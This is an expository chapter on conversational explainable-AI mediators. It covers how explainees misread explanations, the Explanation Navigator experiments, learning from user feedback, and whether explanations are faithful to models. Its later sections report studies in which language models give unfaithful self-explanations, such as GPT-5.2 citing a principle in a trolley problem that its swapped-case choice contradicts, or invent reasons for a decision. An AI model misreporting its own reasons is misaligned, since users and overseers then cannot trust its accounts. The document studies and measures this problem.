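The simplest sign that explainees have understood is that they say so. But people can be satisfied with an answer they haven't understood, and they often don't say anything. In five of the six kinds of dialogue that Madumal and colleagues studied, the most common last move was an explanation, not an acknowledgement. The explainee may have acknowledged earlier points, but usually a question on a new topic showed that the dialogue was over.

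A mediator could instead stop when it has ruled out all the alternatives. If a model classifies a picture as a spider, the mediator could explain why the model didn't answer beetle, then bee, then fly. Feldhus and colleagues point to a proposed measure of how far an explanation rules out other outcomes. But the explainee may not have followed any of the comparisons, so ruling out the alternatives might be enough only in theory. A loan score could also have taken hundreds of values, which is too many to go through one by one.

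The most convincing sign of understanding is that the explainee can predict the model's output. Researchers call this simulatability, and they usually measure it in a separate test after the conversation. Feldhus and colleagues argue that a rigorous evaluation would assess the explainee's understanding often. A mediator could do this during the conversation by asking, "What do you think the model will say if *best* becomes *finest*?"

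With only two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time on balanced cases, and many cases are easy to predict for the wrong reasons. Someone who thinks the model counts compliments will correctly predict that it rates "the year's worst comedy" as negative. The swap to *finest* is a better test because someone with that mistaken belief would predict the wrong verdict. Even so, one correct prediction is weak evidence that the person can predict the model's verdicts on different kinds of input, and a loan officer with thirty applications to process won't want to answer a test question after each one. It seems reasonable to save such questions for training or for decisions where a misunderstanding would have serious consequences.

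Robrecht and colleagues' program leaves a group of related facts when it estimates that the explainee understands each one well enough, or when the explainee asks to move on. This avoids constantly testing the explainee, but the program also ends the explanation based on its estimates, which may be wrong.

### Timing and tone

The records described so far all concern the content of the conversation. Mathur and Desai argue that timing, tone, the personality the system projects and the history of the conversation also affect how people receive an explanation. In their view, an accurate explanation can fail if it is too blunt, too early or too late.

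They make the case through scenarios they adapted from earlier research. Kimi, a student, gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times, and each time an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation of how to solve for *x*. The explanation doesn't address her actual mistake, which is misreading which term to isolate first, not arithmetic. A human tutor would have noticed the pattern and asked her what she thought had gone wrong, or tried an analogy. Margaret's medication app gave her a list of clinical figures. Mathur and Desai point out that the app had weeks of conversations with her to draw on. It could have spread the figures over several turns and checked that she was following.

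These scenarios are plausible, but they are not measurements, and they don't separate the effects of timing and tone from those of content. Mathur and Desai acknowledge that Margaret may also have been confused because the reply was too technical. If so, plainer words might have been enough, without changing the timing or tone. Mathur and Desai also leave open whether people would understand an explanation better, or challenge it more readily, if it came from a warm and cooperative system instead of an authoritative one. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same facts in different tones.

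Kimi's case is stronger because it doesn't depend on tone. The tutor only needed a dialogue state that showed the same explanation had failed twice, and a rule against giving it a third time.

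## Correcting misreadings and using feedback

A person can read a correct explanation accurately and still draw a false conclusion from it. Suppose a mediator tells a loan applicant that her number of past loans lowered her score, and she concludes that she has had too few and should take out another. The feature attribution behind the answer only compares her with an average applicant. It does not show what one more loan would do, so it does not support her conclusion.

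People often draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support, even when the explanation is exactly right. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) showed 200 people four types of explanation for models simple enough to explain without approximation. For each type, participants judged one statement that they could assess from the explanation and one that they couldn't. They did fairly well on the first kind, with 68% correct for a chart of the most important features and 85% for a plot of how two features affect the prediction. On the second kind, where the right answer was "cannot infer from the explanation", the best result was 39%, for counterfactuals. People who wrongly thought they could tell were also more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't, so a mediator can't rely on an explainee to sound unsure when she draws an unsupported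 conclusion.

In 2026, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people to find out how these conclusions arise. All had applied for a credit card before, and none had formal training in machine learning. The participants studied the case of Alex, who had asked for a higher credit limit and received a score of 31 out of 100 from a model. They saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how Alex's score would change if one entry varied and the rest stayed fixed. After each explanation, the interviewer asked four questions, though no single explanation answers all of them: which entries had mattered most, whether a certain entry had helped or hurt, what would happen if that entry increased, and what Alex could change to reach 50.

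The participants generally correctly understood what an explanation showed. When it left out something they needed, they rarely noticed, and they filled the gap with their own assumptions.

- With the feature attribution, four of the nine thought the sign and size of an entry's contribution showed what would happen if that entry increased.
- With the counterfactual, seven thought the entries in the smallest successful change were the ones that had mattered most to the original score.
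- With the curves, all nine ranked the entries by features such as the steepness of the curve, and all nine assumed that the same trends held for other applicants.

The last mistake is easy to make. A steep curve means changing the entry would change the score a lot. But if Alex's payment record is about average, it may have done little to make his score different from other people's. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", because people can't tell what follows from them without knowing how they were made, which the explanations don't show.

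The interviewers then showed the participants a dashboard with all three explanations, which together answered every question. Most participants still didn't treat the explanations as answering different questions. They often picked a favourite and either used the others to support it or ignored them. One participant ranked the entries by their curves, saw that the attribution seemed to match that ranking, and took this as proof that curves can be used to rank entries.

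A chatbot that answered each question with the right type of explanation did not reliably help either. One participant read the attribution and still believed that the entries in the counterfactual were the important ones. The sample was small, and participants used the chatbot only after two rounds of relying on their own interpretation. A chatbot might help more if people used it earlier.

### The Explanation Navigator

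Xuan and colleagues concluded that a mediator has to correct misreadings as well as answer questions. They built the Explanation Navigator to do both, for example when someone looking at Alex's curves asks, "Which factor mattered most?"

1. The Navigator identifies the need. Its language model works out that the user wants a ranking of the entries behind Alex's score.
2. It checks this need against the scope of the explanation on the screen. A knowledge base describes each method's purpose, how it works and what nobody can conclude from it. The entry for curves rules out rankings.
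3. It tells the user why the current explanation can't answer. Each curve varies one entry and holds the others fixed, so it doesn't measure how much Alex's present value contributed to his score.
4. It supplies an explanation that can answer, here a feature attribution, and says why this one is suitable. The curves stay on the screen so that the user can compare the two.

If the current explanation already answers the question, the Navigator skips the last two steps and replies directly.

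The third and fourth steps come from research on how people give up misconceptions. More people give up a false belief when a text names it, explains why it is false and then gives the correct account than when a text gives only the correct account.

The check in step 2 is only as reliable as the knowledge base, which is hard to get right. In the interview study, Xuan and colleagues treated adding up the effects shown in several curves as valid. That can fail for a neural network, where the effect of one entry may depend on another. Their later experiment asked only about single changes. The language model, GPT-5.1, can also choose an unsuitable tool. It picked a suitable one for 83 of 100 sampled questions.

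### The experiment with 316 people

To test the Navigator, Xuan and colleagues gave about half of 316 participants feature attributions and the other half curves. Within each half, one group saw the explanations with a short note on what they show. A second group also had a chatbot that performed only the Navigator's first three steps, so it stated the limits of an explanation but didn't offer a different one. A third group had the full Navigator. Everyone studied two sample applicants, and the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each.

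The chatbots then disappeared, and everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants. Participants could answer four of the ten from the explanation in front of them. For the other six, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | No chatbot | Limits only | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Attribution, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
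| Attribution, all questions | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Curves, all questions | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |

On the answerable questions about curves, the Navigator group scored 13.4 percentage points higher than the group without a chatbot. For attributions, two of the totals don't match the separate scores. Weighting the separate scores four to six gives totals of 44.3% without a chatbot and 71.6% with the Navigator. The gain is about 27 points with either set of totals.

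The Navigator groups did better on both the answerable and the unanswerable questions, so they must have learned, at least in part, to tell the two apart. The overall scores alone don't show this, because a person who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%, which is higher than both groups without a chatbot and nearly as high as the attribution group that learned only the limits. But that person would have got none of the answerable questions right, so greater caution alone can't explain the Navigator groups' better results on those questions.

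The comparison with no chatbot still favors the Navigator. People without a chatbot spent 10.1 minutes on the study, while the others spent about 16. Only the chatbot groups were asked to find out what the explanation could and could not show, and some of the questions suggested to them resembled the test. One suggested question was whether the chart showed the most important factors for this applicant or for all applicants. The test then asked whether a certain factor was the most important for all applicants. A page of worked examples might have produced some of the same gain.

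Comparing the two chatbots is fairer, since their users had the same instructions and spent almost the same time. Adding the fourth step raised scores on the unanswerable questions by 16.0 points for attributions and 26.3 for curves. This is good evidence that a mediator should offer another explanation after stating the limits of the first. It doesn't show that stating the limits is necessary, because no group used a chatbot that only supplied the right explanation. The evidence for that still comes from the nine interviews.

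People who had used the limits-only chatbot, which stated limits without offering an alternative, also rated the attributions as less detailed than people with no chatbot did, although both groups had seen the same charts. Ratings were back up among people who used the full Navigator.

Even the Navigator groups got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong, and they took the test straight after practising. The Navigator also needs a question to work on, so it has nothing to check when an applicant decides to take out another loan without asking about it. Sevastjanova and El-Assady, in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, suggest testing from time to time what the person has understood, then correcting mistakes or switching to another type of explanation. Their paper is a thought experiment and did not try the idea out, but the test question could be as simple as "What would you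 change now?"

### When someone rejects an explanation

Some people understand an explanation but reject it. Suppose the mediator reports that an applicant's postcode lowered the score most, and the loan officer types, "That can't be right." She could mean several things, and each needs a different reply.

- She has misread the explanation, for example as a claim about all applicants. The mediator should say what the explanation covers.
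- She thinks the record is wrong because the applicant has moved. The mediator should correct the postcode and run the model again.
- She doubts that the model really used the postcode. The mediator can change only the postcode and show her what happens to the score.
- She believes the explanation but thinks a bank shouldn't lend by postcode. Her quarrel is with the model, and more explaining won't settle it. The mediator should pass her objection to someone who can change the model.

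*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents that work with people. Uncertainty about a fact calls for inquiry, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may call for negotiation. It adds that disagreement doesn't always mean someone has made an error.

If the mediator can't tell which of these the officer means, it should ask. It shouldn't withdraw a true explanation just because she dislikes it. In the railway game from the previous section, the agent conceded because the opponent's gaze gave it new evidence, but a loan officer who repeats her objection more firmly gives the mediator no new evidence.

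A mediator also has to work out why its explanation failed. Feldhus and colleagues point to advice-giving programs from the early 1990s that recorded how each statement was meant to affect the listener's beliefs. This record helped them recover when a listener misunderstood or objected.

### What feedback can change

Feldhus and colleagues want mediators to learn from such reactions. They see feedback as a possible training signal for the explained model, for the part of the mediator that generates explanations, and for the user model. They would ignore bare statements such as "This explanation is wrong", which don't indicate what to change.

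Updating the user model takes the least work of the three and is the easiest to undo. The officer's objection shows that she didn't expect postcodes to count, so the mediator can tell her the next time they do.

Feedback on length or wording is useful to the explanation generator, but feedback on whether an explanation is believable is dangerous. If developers train the generator to avoid objections, it may learn to give plausible reasons rather than true ones.

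People's ratings of explanations can mislead in the same way. In a small study in *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), people labelling data for a model gave different ratings to explanations of its correct and incorrect predictions. The thesis treats this difference as a useful signal, and it is useful for finding the model's mistakes. But training an explanation generator on such ratings could penalise it for accurately explaining a bad decision.

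The most far-reaching use of feedback is to change the explained model itself. In explanatory interactive learning, people correct the model's reasons as well as its answers. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that diagnoses X-rays accurately by relying on the background of the image. Correcting its answers would achieve little, since most of them are right. A doctor who sees which regions the model used can instead tell it to ignore the background.

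One way to apply such a correction is to penalise the model during training whenever it relies on the forbidden part. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) argues that this doesn't necessarily teach the model the right reasons. For instance, a lending model that can no longer use postcodes might use the distance from the nearest branch instead. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) adds that explanations are an unreliable training target when small changes to the input can alter them.

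### Explanatory debugging

Work on everyday software such as spam filters provides an early and unusually complete example of learning from corrected explanations. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) proposed that a program show how it reached an output and the user explain where it went wrong. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, built this into EluciDebug, a program that sorts messages into folders. Users correct it by dragging bars on a chart, but a mediator could turn a remark like "Go by the word *hockey*, not the sender" into the same kind of correction.

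EluciDebug uses a simple classifier that estimates how likely each word is to appear in messages on each topic:

$$\Pr(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

$F_{wc}$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in the labelled messages on topic $c$, and the sums run over all the words the classifier uses. $p_{wc}$ is a small extra count, normally 1, that prevents a word that has not yet appeared from getting a probability of zero. EluciDebug lets the user change it.

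Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 40 times in the hockey messages, and "Stanley" (as in the Stanley Cup) occurs four times. Its probability is (1 + 4)/(10 + 40), or 0.10. A user who knows that the word matters drags its bar up, which raises its extra count from 1 to 11. The probability immediately becomes (11 + 4)/(20 + 40), or 0.25, as if "Stanley" had occurred ten more times in those messages. EluciDebug also increases the extra counts as more labelled messages arrive, so that new data don't outweigh the correction.

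Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes each to improve a classifier that had started with only ten labelled messages about hockey and baseball. Forty people saw explanations and could add, remove or adjust words, while the other 37 could only label messages. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the first group's classifiers averaged 0.85 and the second group's 0.77. People in the first group labelled 47 messages each, compared with 182 in the second.

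The advantage depended on the set-up. EluciDebug's classifier used only ten words unless the user changed them. When the researchers rebuilt the classifiers using every word in the labelled messages, those from people who had only labelled scored higher, at 0.94 to 0.87. Correcting explanations therefore seems most useful when labelled examples are scarce.

The group with explanations also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked. But they could see a chart of the classifier's important words during the test, and the others couldn't. Most of the difference came from noticing words with no obvious link to the topic, which such a chart shows.

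### When the user is wrong

Kulesza and colleagues wanted systems to always act on feedback, because people stop giving it if it has no effect. They also wanted every correction to be reversible, since a correction can make predictions worse. Both rules suit an email program, where the user decides what belongs in each folder and can hardly be wrong about it.

A bank's model is different because it predicts who will repay, which doesn't depend on the loan officer's opinion. If an officer wrongly believes that young people don't repay, her feedback could build that prejudice into the model and affect applicants she never meets. An undo button would come too late for those already refused. But a surprised expert may also be right. A doctor who objected that asthma can't make pneumonia less dangerous would have exposed a real fault in the model described earlier. The mediator cannot tell from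 the objection alone whether the expert or the model is wrong.

Misreadings add to the risk, because someone who takes "number of loans lowered the score" to mean that having more loans would raise it may try to correct a fault the model doesn't have. In the 2010 study, five of nine students realised that a program worked with probabilities but expected these to behave like fixed rules. A user with that expectation might report an error whenever a familiar word didn't produce the usual label. A mediator should therefore check how someone has understood an explanation before accepting a correction.

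Evidence that people give good feedback comes mostly from easier tasks. Pesenti and colleagues had 713 people correct boxes that a fictitious model had supposedly drawn around faces in blurred photographs. The corrections were generally satisfactory, and it made little difference whether the model's errors came early or late. But nearly everyone knows what a face looks like, so the study doesn't cover people with false beliefs about what a model should use. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) tested its learning method only on simulated users who always gave the correct label.

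One safeguard is to challenge feedback that looks inconsistent. *Talking Back* (2025) describes a system called Frank, which objects when a user labels a new example differently from a very similar earlier one. The user can withdraw the new label, change the old one or insist. The paper also suggests letting the user give a reason for the difference, for example that one property is much larger in the new case. Challenging inconsistent labels would catch slips, but not a prejudice that someone applies consistently.

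For a model that many people depend on, it seems safer to treat each correction as a proposal. The mediator can update its model of the user immediately, and store the proposed change with the input, the explanation and the person's reason. Developers can then test the change on cases that weren't used in training. If the proposal is to stop using postcodes, for example, they would train a second model without them and compare how well the two models predict repayment and how they treat applicants from each neighbourhood.

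## Whether the explanations are faithful to the model

If a loan officer reports a fault in a model because of a false explanation, developers may try to fix something that was never wrong. Suppose the bank's model turned down an applicant because of her postcode, but the officer is told that her income was too low. The explanation could have become false at any of three points.

- The explanation method misdescribes the model. The mediator runs a feature attribution, which wrongly scores income above postcode, and reports this result accurately.
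- The wording misstates the method's output. The attribution puts postcode first, but the language model that writes the reply puts income first.
- A language model misreports its own reasons. Here there is no separate mediator. A language model turned down the application itself, and when the officer asks why, it writes that the income was too low.

The officer reads the same sentence in all three cases, but a developer would look for the error in a different place for each. A self-explanation doesn't come from a separate analysis that researchers could rerun, so they have to test it against what the model does. LLMCheckup, which offers both tool results and a language model's own explanations, can go wrong in all three ways.

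### When the method misdescribes the model

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) tested mediators on models that play Crafter, an open-world game in which players gather resources, make tools and meet monsters. They trained three models with different rewards, so that one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Two of these models can make the same move in the same situation for different reasons, so a mediator can't explain the move just by knowing the game.

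The mediators answered 41 questions, such as why a player was making a pickaxe and not a sword. A language model read each answer and derived five predictions from it, each about what the player would do if the situation changed in a particular way. Kim, Mun and colleagues then made each change, ran the player and scored the answer by how many predictions came true.

Mediators that picked explanation tools and put the results into words without checking them scored 0.17 or 0.18 out of 1 for the truth of their answers, depending on their design. A language model with no tools scored 0.14, so the tools made almost no difference. The answers scored 0.99 for fluency. Kim, Mun and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the tools. SHAP, for example, gives an approximation that can be wrong for a complex model, and the mediator repeats it as fact. Their score can't separate the tools' errors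 from those the language model added, so it is only indirect evidence about the tools.

They then added a step in which the mediator tests the claims in its draft. Suppose the mediator wrote that the player made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. It removes the iron and runs the player again. If the player still makes the pickaxe, the mediator drops or rewrites the claim. If the test is inconclusive, it leaves the claim out or says that it is uncertain. This step raised the score to 0.46. Telling the language model to reconsider its draft without running any tests gave 0.18, so the improvement came from running the player.

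The test suits this mediator well because the mediator checks its claims with the same kind of edits that the scoring uses. A mediator can also score higher by making a few simple claims, which lead to easier predictions, so the score doesn't measure the share of true statements in an answer. Language models from one family wrote the answers and derived the predictions, and no people took part. With checking, the mediator uses about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 without it. Even so, the increase from 0.18 to 0.46 is large. A loan model is easier to edit and rerun than a player in a game.

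Kim, Mun and colleagues also found that a familiar task can make an explanation look more faithful than it is. A language model without tools scored 0.74 on TalkToModel's three datasets, which cover diabetes, credit and reoffending. The researchers' own mediator scored 0.70 and TalkToModel scored 0.65, while random explanations would score 0.50. The language model could score well without looking at the models it was explaining, because anyone who knows that high glucose suggests diabetes can guess how a diabetes model behaves.

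To remove this advantage, they retrained each model without its most important feature, such as glucose. On the reoffending data, the language model without tools fell from 0.78 to 0.54, which is close to chance. The mediator that checked its claims stayed about the same across the three datasets, at 0.71. A bank testing its mediator should therefore include cases where the model does something a sensible person wouldn't expect, because in ordinary cases a good guess looks the same as a faithful explanation.

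### When the wording misstates the result

A reply can also be false even when the method is right. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues measured this for their mediator SimXAI. For 71 questions, they wrote by hand what the tool should return, then checked whether the reply preserved that information and added nothing unsupported. Replies met both conditions for 93.6% of the questions about a sentiment model and 91.5% of those about heart-rate prediction.

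Those error rates are a bigger problem in a conversation than in a test of single replies. People in the SimXAI user study took ten turns on average. If errors occur independently at these rates, about half of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one unsupported reply.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* describes the errors in more detail. The study covers 400 people whom a model had turned down for credit, promotion or law school, or assigned to remedial classes. Five language models received the three largest SHAP values for each person, with some background, and wrote an explanation. Another language model extracted the claims for comparison with the SHAP results. The researchers checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct.

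| Language model | Feature values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

All five models copied most values correctly. They differed most on direction, meaning whether a feature had counted for or against the person. In 86% of the direction errors, the explanation blamed the refusal on something that had helped the person. For example, the credit model favoured applicants with no checking account, which sounds wrong, and GPT-4o mini always reported the opposite. The study calls such statements "plausible falsehoods", and they are hard to catch because readers expect the false version.

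These errors affected women more than men. In a dataset of Saudi employees, one to five years of experience counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had that much experience, so GPT-4o mini got the direction of the most important feature right for only 37% of the women, compared with 70% of the men. Giving the language model less information about people's sex or age would not have solved the problem, because the years of experience triggered the error.

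The language models sometimes invented a reason. For a third of the students, all three of the largest SHAP values pointed towards passing, so the language models were instructed to explain an assignment to remedial classes using only signs that the student would pass. Ministral and Mistral Large often presented one of these good signs as a bad one. Some students who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". A mediator could avoid this by always including the features that counted most against the person, even when they are not among the top three.

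This looks like the easiest of the three kinds of error to fix. The two best models in the table rarely reversed a direction, and newer models are even more capable. He and Martens's check can catch many of the remaining errors in rank, direction and value by comparing replies with the SHAP results. The risk is greatest for a developer who chooses a small model to save money and doesn't check its replies.

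Rewriting can also make a true explanation less informative. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) studied three language models that answer questions about a passage. They used an attribution method to find which part of the passage most influenced an answer, then gave this information to another language model, which had to predict the answer to a different question. A fixed template that quoted the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 9.9 to 16.9 percentage points. When GPT-4o mini rewrote the attribution results in more fluent prose, the gain was only 1.7 to 2.4 points.

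### When a model misreports its own reasons

In 2022, Feldhus and colleagues did not expect self-explanations to be faithful. They cited a 2021 study by Wiegreffe and colleagues as evidence that models that write free-text rationales could not explain themselves faithfully. Developers usually trained those models on reasons written by people. Current language models can explain an answer without that special training, and researchers have since found that these explanations carry some information about the models' behavior.

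Determining whether explanations are faithful to the model required a new kind of test. Researchers had mostly looked for failures, such as by planting a misleading hint in a question and checking whether the model's explanation mentioned using it. As models improve, they are misled by fewer hints, so these tests can detect fewer failures. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

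Mayne, Kang and colleagues proposed an alternative test in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should show how a model makes its decisions, and so help someone predict what it will do in similar cases.

1. A language model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
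2. The researchers pick a second patient from the same dataset who differs from the first in at most two features, for example in age.
3. Another language model, the predictor, sees both patients and the answer about the first. It predicts the answer about the second, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The original model answers the question about the second patient, which shows whether each prediction was right.

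Mayne and colleagues turn the results into a score called normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Suppose predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanations and 78% with them. The gain is 8 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 8/30, or about 0.27. An NSG of 1 means that predictors with the explanations are always right, 0 means the explanations don't help, and a negative value means they make predictions less accurate.

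Dividing by the gap makes easy and hard tasks comparable. A rise from 90% to 93% gives an NSG of 0.30, higher than in the first example even though the rise is smaller. But when predictors are already right nearly every time, a few lucky guesses can change the score a lot.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions. The pairs came from seven datasets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, people leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Explanations helped for every model, and the NSG, averaged over five predictors, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%.

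Averaged over all the models, the gain was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Larger Qwen models gave better explanations of their own decisions than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no clear trend with size. So a bank can't assume that a larger or newer model will explain its decisions more faithfully.

### Do models know something about themselves?

An explanation might help a predictor without containing any self-knowledge. If a model says that a patient has heart disease, any sensible reason for that answer may help someone guess what the model would say about a similar patient. To measure how much of the gain comes from this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

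| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other explanations came from stronger models. Part of the advantage could come from a model having access to the reasoning it wrote before answering, but the Gemma models, which don't write out such reasoning, also had an advantage. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide.

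That conclusion seems right, but the table also shows that this knowledge adds little. Explanations by other models produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what a predictor learns from a model's explanation of its own answer is what another competent model would have said about that answer.

Hong and Roth found a similar pattern in reasoning that a model writes before it answers. It raised the share of exactly correct predictions of the model's answers by 18.4 to 24.0 percentage points, while explanations written after the answer raised it by only 2.8 to 4.5. However, much of the reasoning was about the passage rather than the model. Llama 3's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for predictions of its own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for predictions of the other models' answers.

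### Explanations that mislead

Some explanations misled the predictors. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the next answer wrong after reading it. Among the ten models they list results for, the rate of highly misleading explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model. It was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

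The clearest example from Mayne and colleagues is a trolley problem in which a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect the car to continue again if the men and women were swapped, but when the researchers swapped them, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on this question.

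In the wider results for the income task, explanations were most often misleading when the two people differed in education or occupation, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect. This pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that the model was hiding a bias behind a respectable principle. Mayne and colleagues think the failures mostly show how hard it is for models to describe their reasoning about the concepts most relevant to the task. An explanation that fails for this reason misleads the reader as much as one that hides a bias.

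Chance can't account for most of the failures either. A language model may answer the same question differently at different times, and no explanation could let a predictor foresee that. Mayne and colleagues asked two of the models the same questions many times to estimate the highest NSG that a perfect predictor could reach. The estimate was 77.8% for a Qwen model, whose actual NSG was 35.6%, and 91.0% for a Gemma model, whose actual NSG was 34.9%.

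### Limits of the evidence

The predictors in this study were language models, which may read an explanation differently from a loan officer, though *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also reports some gain for people. Every task was a choice between two answers. A travel assistant recommending a town can choose from thousands, and researchers haven't settled how to measure NSG for such open answers.

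Each predictor also read just one explanation and couldn't ask questions about it. In a conversation, a doubtful predictor could have asked GPT-5.2, "Would you also have continued if they had been women?" The answer might have exposed the false principle or repeated it.

An average is also of little use for judging a single explanation. A loan officer may know that 7% of a model's explanations are highly misleading, but not whether the one on her screen is. The models had no clear reason to conceal anything in these tasks, so the results may not hold for a model that has one.

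An explanation can help people predict a model's decisions without naming their real cause. If a bank's language model decides by postcode but its explanation cites income, predictors who rely on that explanation will still get many decisions right, because income and postcode tend to be correlated. The study's design limits this problem because the two people in a pair differ in at most two features. Some pairs would therefore differ in income but not in postcode, and the false explanation would mislead predictors on those pairs.

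### Do the tests suit self-explanations?

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations. They mainly meant tests that alter the input, for example by removing the words an explanation names, and then check whether the output changes. They left out simulatability, so their argument doesn't directly address NSG, but each of their reasons bears on it.

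Because language models are not deterministic, the same model can give the same input two different answers, or the same answer with two different explanations. A single run therefore proves little, and researchers have good reason to run each test several times. Testing is still worthwhile, since the repeated runs by Mayne and colleagues show that researchers can measure this variation and allow for it.

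Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that small changes to a prompt, such as removing a comma or asking for an explanation, can change a language model's answer. If a model changes its verdict after someone deletes *best* from a film review, the damaged grammar may be the cause. Explanations vary with the prompt too. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) asked language models which features mattered when they judged whether two records described the same thing. Across different prompts, ChatGPT-5's rankings had an average correlation of 0.6, where 1 means the same order. At that level, about one pair of features in five swaps places from one prompt to another.

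This objection is strong against tests that delete words but weaker against NSG, where both questions describe real people in the same format and each pair serves as its own comparison, with and without the explanation. A test that alters the input can also include a control. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) includes one for cases where a model says it rejected an option because it lacks something. The researchers add the missing fact to the option's description and ask again, then do the same in a separate run with an unrelated sentence of about the same length. If both additions change the model's choice equally often, the test gives no evidence that the stated reason affected the choice.

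The remaining reason is that a language model may ignore its input and rely on what it already knows. For example, it may still classify a review as positive after someone removes every word that expresses an opinion. But a test should detect this, because if a model says it relied on those words and gives the same answer without them, its explanation is probably false. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede this. Their better point is that altered texts can look unnatural and provoke odd behaviour, such as a refusal to answer.

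A harder problem is the assumption, which they mention only briefly, that each part of the input contributes independently. In the invented film review, *best* added most to the positive score, but *unpredictable* is enough to keep the review positive without it. A model that correctly named *best* as the most important word would therefore fail a test that requires the verdict to change when the word is removed. Measuring the change in the score instead would avoid this.

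Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to study whether self-explanations help people make good decisions, not only whether they are faithful. They suggest treating a self-explanation as an argument to weigh rather than a report of what happened inside the model. A doctor can use an argument for a diagnosis regardless of how the model produced it, because she can check it against the patient. But a loan applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her needs the model's actual reason to work out what to change or contest. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Their proposal therefore still depends on tests of faithfulness, and their objections are best read as advice on how to improve those tests.

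### Training for faithful self-explanation

If self-explanations are only partly faithful, developers might train models to write more faithful ones. But nobody has a collection of true explanations to train on, because nobody knows a language model's real reasons. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) instead built explanations that were more likely to be faithful than the model's own (*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*).

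They used three classification tasks: the sentiment of short messages, the topic of news articles, and whether one sentence follows from another. For each text, they blanked out one word at a time and measured how much the model's confidence in its own answer fell:

$$I(w) = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x_{-w})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, $x$ is the text and $x_{-w}$ is the text with word $w$ blanked out. If a model gives a 90% probability that "I hate waking up early" is negative, and only 55% without *hate*, the influence of *hate* is 0.35. The word with the highest influence was the basis for three training explanations. One names the word, one repeats the sentence with the word blanked out, and one replaces the word to suggest the opposite answer, as in "I love waking up early."

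Doi and colleagues trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2, an open language model. They then tested the explanations on new texts by making the change each explanation implied. An explanation passed if the model's answer changed. These are the results for the larger model on sentiment.

| Type of self-explanation | Passed before training | Passed after training |
|---|---|---|
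| Names the most important word | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blanks out the most important word | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Changes a word to reverse the answer | 30.3% | 59.5% |

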